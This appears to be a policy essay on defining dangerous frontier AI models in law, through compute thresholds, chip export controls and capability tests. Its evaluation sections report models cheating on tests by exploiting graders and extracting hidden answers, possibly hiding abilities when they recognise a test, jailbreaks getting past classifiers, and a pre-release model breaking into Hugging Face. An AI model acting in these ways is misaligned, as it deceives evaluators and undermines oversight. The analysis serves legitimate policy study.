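Distillation lets a developer train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens that the teacher generated. By the formula, this takes 1.8 × 10²² operations, less than a five-thousandth of 10²⁶. The student also needs ordinary pre-training, but its total doesn't include the compute-intensive training that gave the teacher the ability.

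Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as Europe does, hardly changes this. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher with a trillion parameters uses only about 2 × 10²³ operations to write the 100 billion tokens. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. At a price of $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, training the student on those tokens would cost about $18,000, so a cost threshold is a poor way to catch distillation, which is attractive because it's cheap.

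Fine-tuning raises a similar problem about who is responsible. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modification must use more than 10²⁵. Few companies come near this, since fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pre-training. California's law has much the same effect, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold.

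The one-third rule is a sensible way to divide paperwork. A small firm that adapts a model for dentists shouldn't have to document how another company trained it, and the original provider keeps its own duties. But the rule is a poor guide to danger, because it allows more additional training on models that took more compute to build, while the same amount of specialist training is more worrying on a strong model than on a weak one.

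Training-compute thresholds do not count inference compute, the compute used to run a model. Suppose a model finds a working exploit for a piece of software in 2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can check each one automatically, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The model's training compute does not change. A legislature could add a limit on inference compute, but it would have to choose what to count. Pistillo and colleagues note that a widely used model's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. That total mostly measures the model's popularity. Compute per task is more relevant, but the user often sets it, after the developer has determined whether the law applies.

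### SB 1047 and the small-model objection

California's legislature tried two ways of dealing with drift in a single bill, SB 1047. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained above that threshold in 2024, as judged by common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

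This clause would have applied to an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 if its developer should have foreseen the performance. But if the best models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer, there was no 2024 model above 10²⁶ to compare with, so a developer would have had to estimate such a model's scores by extrapolation. The clause also fixed the standard at 2024 performance. The compute needed to meet it would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations by 2028 if it dropped threefold a year, or to about 8 × 10²² if it dropped sixfold. The bill would therefore gradually have covered quite small developers whose models were no longer near the frontier.

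The final version dropped the clause and added a cost floor. To be covered, a model had to both exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The Institute for Law & AI paper points out that the two versions guard against opposite errors, because the May clause widened the definition as efficiency improved, while the cost floor narrowed it as compute got cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and prices halved every two years, a developer in 2030 could use almost 8 × 10²⁶ operations and remain exempt. A state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

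Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

Newsom's point about small models is correct, and distillation has made it stronger. But it's an odd reason to have no law at all, because a rule that covers some dangerous models is better than no rule, unless it makes people complacent or prevents a better one. Legislators could also have answered the objection with an amendment, such as a lower threshold for biological models like the one in Executive Order 14110. They had already removed the only clause that covered models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, although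 that clause compared general performance and so would probably have missed a narrow model that was good only at designing toxins. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, which makes an imprecise threshold easier to accept.

### From supercomputers to chips

Governments have used hardware performance in export law for much longer than they have counted training operations. The American supercomputer controls of the 1990s measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The government had to keep raising the threshold, and the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 by 2002.

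Raising the limit couldn't fix the problems with MTOPS as a measure. It described a single machine, but engineers had learned to link many cheap computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did a supercomputer's work. The theoretical rating also became a worse guide to how fast newer processors ran real programs. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a formula called adjusted peak performance.

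A performance threshold can remain in law long after ordinary computers exceed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department rule that first restricted AI chip exports to China, reprints an entry for microprocessors with a clock speed above 25 megahertz, which desktop computers reached around 1990.

The new part of the 2022 rule required a licence for a chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of performance. Exporters calculated the score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. The rule included the data exchange condition because training a large model means splitting the work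 among thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. The company then sold China the A800, which had the same processing speed but a link of 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with the more powerful H100, selling China a version called the H800. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but needed no licence under this test because its link was too slow. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

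A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition about data exchange, renamed the score "total processing performance" (TPP), and kept 4,800 as the main limit. It also added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 now fell under the strictest tier if its density was 5.92 or more. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the changes were meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the total power of one restricted chip. For example, three chips that each have a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 250 square millimetres would together match one chip with a TPP of 4,800, but each has a density of 6.4 and so needs a licence.

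The 2023 rule also created a lower tier, for chips with either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its chip measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9. The H20 is 32 points below the TPP threshold in the first test and 0.3 below the density threshold in the second.

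The H20 did arithmetic more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory. Memory speed often limits how quickly a model can generate text, so the chip suited inference, which was contributing more to models' capabilities than before. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and described the restricted chips by their memory and interconnect bandwidth. Three months later the government said it would allow sales again.

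These rules were also harder to apply than one might expect of a numerical threshold. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 version. Others said there were several ways to calculate a chip's speed, and the agency rewrote its technical notes in response. The 2023 rule exempts chips with a performance score below 4,800 if they are "not designed or marketed" for data centres, so a chip's legal status can depend on how it is marketed.

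### Chip controls at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since loosened the limits. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, officials consider exports to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900. The government appears to have chosen these thresholds to accommodate existing chips, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia designed new chips to comply with the limits.

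The 2022 rule relied on the highest speed that a manufacturer claimed in its manual or brochure. An independent American laboratory must now test samples of each shipment before export, so outsiders can verify a chip's performance more reliably, even though the limit is more than four times as high.

Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Members of Congress want to attach stricter limits to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

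Remote access had been the largest gap. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could apparently rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. The agency released an interim rule on 16 November to stop this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that covered chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work. The same rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models' weights needed export licences.

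Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. A company at the limit could therefore train a model just below the European threshold in a year. If compute requirements fall threefold annually, that model would roughly match one that needed almost 10²⁶ operations two years earlier. Inference is even harder to contain this way because separate queries, unlike training, don't need closely linked machines. A customer could spread queries over several unconnected data centres and stay under the limit at each.

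Companies could also have calculated every TPP correctly and still been wrong about what the law allowed. The agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the agency now maintains that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because that year's rule covered exports "for an entity" based in China.

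### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds are easiest to defend as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, rather than as a test of which models are dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues would use a threshold this way, with some means of updating it. False positives are tolerable if the next step is a report or a round of tests, because the developer of a harmless model then loses only some time and money. A threshold can also be applied before training starts. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations already knows that it will exceed the threshold, and can secure its computers and arrange evaluations in advance.

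Under this approach, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability is partly an advantage. If new capabilities usually appear first in the models trained with the most compute, a regulator that watches those models sees the capabilities before they spread. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that people could use this time to understand a capability and prepare defences. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a dangerous ability that first appears at 10²⁶ operations comes within reach of a developer with a tenth of that compute after about two years.

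That interval is much shorter if someone distils the large model or publishes its weights, and it may not exist for specialized biological models, which can be dangerous with far less compute. The argument also depends on someone examining the models that exceed the threshold. If exceeding it leads straight to a ban or a pause, no later review can correct mistakes, so the argument supports the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 much better than it supports the 10²⁵ pause in the superintelligence bill.

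## Why a result on one task does not settle what a model can do

The same model can pass or fail a test depending on the harness, the compute it may use during the test, and the rule for scoring its work. A legislature that distrusts training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability could instead use an activity-specific test, with a pass mark on one worrying task. This seems more direct than counting training operations, but the result would depend on those three choices as well as on the model.

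### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal, then reach the goal in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize, the organization behind the games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

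The first, the Standard harness, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons, but this doesn't explain the gap. At the "high" setting, the model scored 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. At "low", it scored 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 against about $26,000.

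OpenAI had complained two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest that OpenAI was right about how much the harness matters.

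TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol used different harnesses, Provider Adapter for Astra and Standard for Sol. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but under a law with a pass mark of 80 per cent, Astra's classification would depend on which harness was used.

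ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A law about danger should probably give more weight to the Provider Adapter score, since a competent attacker would use the best harness available. But neither score measures danger, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Solving all of them would show only that a model learns unfamiliar puzzle games quickly.

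### How to score a model that cheats

When the research non-profit METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it had trouble scoring the results. METR expresses such results as a "50 per cent time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task disallows, instead of solving the task within its intended limits. In some runs, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used for grading. In another task, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

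METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives the model a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, it has no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate rises to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

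Suppose a statute classed a model as dangerous if its time horizon exceeded 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. It isn't obvious which method the legislature should choose. A model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work honestly, so marking the run as a failure may understate its ability. But counting the run as a success credits the model with programming it never did. And if the legislature is worried about hacking, it may be more alarmed by a model that breaks into the grading system than by one that passes honestly.

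The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warns that a model may appear to have a capability when it has really exploited the test. AISI found that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it. In its cyber tests, The Decoder reports, the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

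A long time horizon doesn't make a model dangerous either, since it is just as useful in a programming assistant. METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not pose one danger, enabling fully automated AI research. But its own measurement was too uncertain to support that conclusion, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

### A statute based on a simulated attack

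A test of whether a model can attack computer networks is closer to what legislators fear. AISI's test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A hypothetical statute could define a model as dangerous if it completes this attack in at least half of its runs.

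AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10. Based on these results, only the later checkpoint would be dangerous under the statute.

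An early and a later version of the model were both called Mythos Preview. The research organization Epoch AI attributes part of a public disagreement about the model's cyber abilities to the shared name, because some people were discussing tests of one version and some were discussing tests of the other. A statute would have to specify whether a finding applies to one set of parameters or to everything the developer releases under the same name.

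Ten runs are also too few to measure a model's underlying success rate precisely, because the number of successes varies by chance. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The table gives exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals for four results. Three are AISI's, and the fourth is from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 was developed by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the model's weights.

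| Model | Runs completed | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

Only Kimi K3's interval is entirely on one side of 50 per cent. With ten runs, any result from two to eight successes is compatible with a true success rate either above or below 50 per cent. A model with a true rate of 40 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of completing five or more runs, which would make it dangerous under the statute, while a model with a true rate of 60 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of completing four or fewer and falling outside the definition.

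What a court could infer depends on how it reads the statute. If "half of its runs" means the runs actually carried out, 6 successes in 10 settles the question, but the developer could run the test again, get 4 in 10, and argue that the second set counts instead. If the phrase means the underlying rate, the court has to treat the runs as evidence of that rate. If every rate was considered equally likely beforehand, 6 successes in 10 imply about a 73 per cent chance that the underlying rate is at least half, and 3 in 10 imply about an 11 per cent chance. So the newer checkpoint's result might be enough in a civil case, where the standard is usually "more likely than not", but it would fall far short of the standard for a criminal conviction.

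The court should also be careful about concluding from these runs alone that the newer checkpoint was better. If both checkpoints had the same underlying success rate of about half, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence comes from AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint could not complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 runs.

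Sampling error is the easiest of these problems to fix. About 100 runs would reduce the margin of error to roughly ten percentage points either way. The cost should be manageable, since AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average run at about $10 on a set of narrower tasks. But more runs on The Last Ones would still give the court evidence from only one network.

The pass mark is hard to defend too, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. The company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the scaling study, has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $100 a run, a model that succeeded in 3 of 10 runs would cost about $333 per success, and one that succeeded in 1 of 10 would cost $1,000. That difference would matter little to a criminal hoping to extort a million dollars.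 On a real network, though, a failed attempt could alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

A small change to the scoring would alter which models the statute covers. The earlier Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The statute covers none of them because it requires full attacks in half the runs. If it required half the steps on average instead, it would cover all three.

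### How much compute the model may use

AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens per run, and these results depend on that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the hypothetical statute had set the limit at 10 million, none of those models would have counted as dangerous under it.

Raising the token limit also has a large effect on AISI's narrower cyber tasks. AISI measures performance on these tasks with an 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. In its earlier work with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success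 rate. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That increase could put the model over a threshold in a risk assessment.

A model's results can depend on how many answers it may submit and what feedback it receives, as well as on its token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The study gave the models larger token limits, summarized earlier work when the record became too long, and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in another it received only an acknowledgement. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark, but the value of feedback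 and of extra tokens varied. According to AISI's summary of the research, every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This makes the compute budget especially important in a law about cyberattacks, because an attacker can often see immediately whether an exploit worked. It may matter less for advice about laboratory work, where the result of a step can take days to appear.

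A fixed token limit also becomes less accurate over time. AISI finds that models need more compute for tasks that would take a person longer, so the limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious attacks tend to be long. It also finds that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. The same limit will therefore tend to understate what models can do by more with each generation, and a statute that relies on it will miss more of the models it is meant to cover.

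But a large budget doesn't turn a weak model into a strong one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the gains from a larger budget shrink and eventually stop. It estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. So each model probably has a maximum score on a given task with a given harness. A tester can only find it by raising the budget until the score stops improving, and Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens.

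### From completing a task to causing harm

Even an exact success rate on The Last Ones would only measure performance on a simulation that is easier than many real targets. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have built in a route for the attack. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Legislators would have to decide whether that ability, though serious, is enough to call a model dangerous.

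In biology, a model's success on a task is further removed from harm, because a person has to do physical work with the model's advice. A randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested how much that advice helps beginners. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet.

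Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the whole process, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A statute that relied on a written biology test could have classed the same models as dangerous, although the trial found no clear increase in what novices achieved in the laboratory.

The models may still have helped. With only nine successes in total, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to about 7 in favour of the models, so the trial can't rule out that the models doubled a novice's chance of success. The group with models also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by enough to exclude chance. Newer models have since overtaken the mid-2025 models the participants used. The trial is good evidence that a model with high scores on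 written tests doesn't necessarily turn novices into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model released in late 2026, and it didn't test how much models help trained biologists.

### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Failing a test is usually weaker evidence of what a model can do than passing one without cheating. The Cooling Tower test focuses on operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial processes. The earlier Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the IT part of the network. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An official who took the failure as proof of inability would have been relying on an attempt that never tested that skill.

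Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It can involve a better harness, a larger budget, better prompts or further training. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work across many tasks, and they treat their results as a lower bound on what a tester could elicit. A skilled attacker with months to work on one target might do better. But if passing the statutory test brings expensive duties, a company that runs the test itself has little reason to look for the prompt that makes its model pass.

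The model may also recognize that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. AISI ran an AI agent in a closed environment and tried to hide who was operating it, but the agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of the people involved.

A model can recognize a test and still give an accurate result. But it might do worse in the test than it would elsewhere, because training has taught it to hide an ability or because its developer wants it to fail. Recognizing the test doesn't show that this happened, but underperformance would be hard to detect from the score alone, and an official test with a published format would be easy to recognize. Regulators have faced this problem before with ordinary software in Volkswagen diesel cars, which detected the official emissions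 test and reduced their emissions while it was running.

### Saturation and transfer

Researchers call a test saturated once models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. AISI's narrower cyber suite is close to saturated. It has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

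Saturation matters even if a statute uses only a pass-or-fail result, because a test that nearly every new model passes no longer picks out the ones that need special treatment. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. By August 2026 at least five models had done so, although most still fell short of the hypothetical pass mark. AISI is building networks with active defences because it expects undefended ones to stop distinguishing between the most capable models. A legislature that had written The Last Ones into a statute would have to amend the statute to use the new networks.

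Passing one test also doesn't guarantee success at a related task. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve writing exploits for known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The most capable models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, another hacking test, once. If a statute classed a model as dangerous after a single success, Kimi K3's status would depend on which of the two tests the drafters had chosen.

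AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. A new model could therefore be better at hacking in general but no longer legally count as dangerous because it happened to do worse on the one task in the statute.

A general-purpose model has no built-in task to grade, so evaluators construct scenarios meant to represent a wider ability. Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios often don't resemble what people use the models for, and that the link between a measured capability and performance on a particular real-world task is therefore often quite tenuous.

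A result on one task is still some evidence about others, because abilities tend to go together. UK AISI and CAISI combine results from many tasks into one estimate of a model's cyber capability, which would make little sense if success at one hacking task had no bearing on the others. For Kimi K3 they had only the browser exploit results, so they gave its estimate a wider margin of error. A single test result can reasonably inform a judgement in this way, but the hypothetical statute makes no allowance for the margin of error. A test of network attacks also gives very little evidence about whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

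### Fixing the test conditions

Defenders of activity-specific tests can reasonably reply that the statute could solve much of this by fixing the test conditions. It could name the version of the network and the harness, state whether safeguards are active, allow 100 million tokens per run, require 100 runs on the exact checkpoint the company plans to release, and count cheating as failure. Any two competent laboratories should then get similar results.

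If the test conditions were fixed, a developer could find out before release whether its model reached the pass mark, and it couldn't choose a poor harness to keep the model below that mark. A court wouldn't have to decide which set of runs counted. Evaluators already fix conditions for similar reasons. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, although it acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. ARC Prize's Standard harness also provides a common basis for comparison.

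But attackers don't have to use the harness that a law specifies. If a law had adopted ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's official score would be 62.7 per cent, even though OpenAI had built the features behind the 99.9 per cent result for its users. A common harness may also suit one company's models better than another's, so equally capable models may get different scores under identical conditions.

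Some test conditions would stay useful longer than others. A limit in dollars would let the tester buy more tokens as prices fell, just as an attacker could, but it would not account for improvements in harnesses. The statute could instead tell the tester to use the best harness reasonably available and to keep increasing the budget until the score levelled off. AISI is working on a version of the budget instruction, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". These instructions would keep up with the technology much better than a fixed number, but they would bring back the kind of judgement that fixed conditions were supposed to remove, because somebody would have to decide which harness was reasonably available and whether the score had levelled off.

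Another option is to put the details in a regulation, which an agency can change more easily than a legislature can change a statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that specific, objective capability criteria may suit regulations better than statutes, especially if they need frequent updating. An agency could then replace obsolete budgets and harnesses more easily. But a developer could still game a published test by training its model to fail it while leaving closely related abilities intact. The agency could keep the test secret, but then developers couldn't check their own models in advance, which was one of the main reasons to fix the test conditions.

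Fixed conditions also make a pass stronger evidence than a failure. A model that completes The Last Ones without cheating can do the task under the test conditions, whatever is later discovered about harnesses. But a model that fails may succeed next month with better tools or a larger budget. A legislature could therefore reasonably use a fixed test to bring models under closer scrutiny, but it should be much more reluctant to exempt a model for failing one.

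## Whether safeguards and access limits change the answer

Anyone who tests a model also has to decide whether to leave its safeguards on. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look harmful. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Testing the underlying model would give the same result for both products, but they might get different results if tested with their safeguards on.

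A law could judge the bare model, the product with its safeguards, or the product in a particular user's hands. Three days after the release, the US government restricted both products in an order that mixed all three approaches.

### The model, the product and the user

Under Executive Order 14110, a model with dangerous abilities met the order's definition even if the developer supplied it with safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. The main argument for this rule is that safeguards can fail while the ability remains. A user may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a thief who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safety classifiers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspected no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant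 to jailbreaks.

But under this rule a company that spends heavily on classifiers gets no legal credit for them, which is hard to defend if the definition triggers a ban. Outside testers may also be unable to reach the model without its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. A law that judges the model without safeguards must therefore require developers to give assessors that version.

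The case for judging the product is that the public uses only the product. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that models of this class could give malicious users serious help unavailable elsewhere, and it added the classifiers for that reason. If the classifiers work, a law that ignores them treats Fable 5 as though it were Mythos 5.

If the law took safeguards into account, a product's legal status would last only until someone found a good enough jailbreak. Blocking rates can also mislead, because an attacker can keep trying. Even if a classifier stops 99 per cent of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a company that monitors accounts may ban the person much sooner. An assessor would therefore have to judge the monitoring as well as the classifier.

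Judging the product in a user's hands accounts for the fact that the same ability can help both a bank's security team and a thief trying to rob the bank. Governor Newsom similarly objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. The setting matters most for accidents, since an occasional error is more serious in software that runs a power station than in software that drafts emails. Considering the setting is less useful against deliberate misuse, because the attacker chooses it.

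The EU's AI Act takes into account how many users a model has, but not who they are. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, the criteria include its number of registered end users. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as manipulation or a fault that affects thousands of companies at once. It is a poor guide to the danger of hacking or weapons development, because a criminal who wants a working exploit will look for the most capable model he can get, even if it has few other users.

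### Released weights, restricted access and internal use

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the difference between the model and the product mostly disappears. The classifiers run on the developer's servers, so a person who downloads the weights doesn't get them, and can use fine-tuning to remove any refusals trained into the model. The developer can't choose the users, count them reliably or withdraw the model later. Lawmakers should therefore assume that users of an open-weight model can reach everything it can do. But a definition based only on the bare model would give Fable 5 the same status whether Anthropic sold access to it or published its weights. Publication would be far more dangerous, so a law with such a definition needs a separate rule about release.

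Mythos 5 is the more dangerous product because it has fewer safeguards, but its users are organizations that Anthropic has chosen. A law based on how dangerous the product is would restrict Mythos 5 more than Fable 5. A law based on who the users are might restrict Fable 5 more, since almost anyone could open a Fable account. Restricted access also depends on the chosen organizations' security, because a thief who took over one of their accounts would get the version with fewer safeguards.

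A developer can also use a model internally before it has any outside users, as OpenAI did with the pre-release model that broke into Hugging Face in July. There may be no finished product to judge at that stage. A definition based on the bare model covers this case, but one based on users covers it only if employees count as users.

It is probably most defensible to base duties to test, report and protect weights on what a model can do without safeguards, and to base limits on what the developer may release, and to whom, on the safeguards and access limits in place. This would preserve the purpose of Executive Order 14110's rule and still give companies a reason to build good safeguards.

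### The order of 12 June

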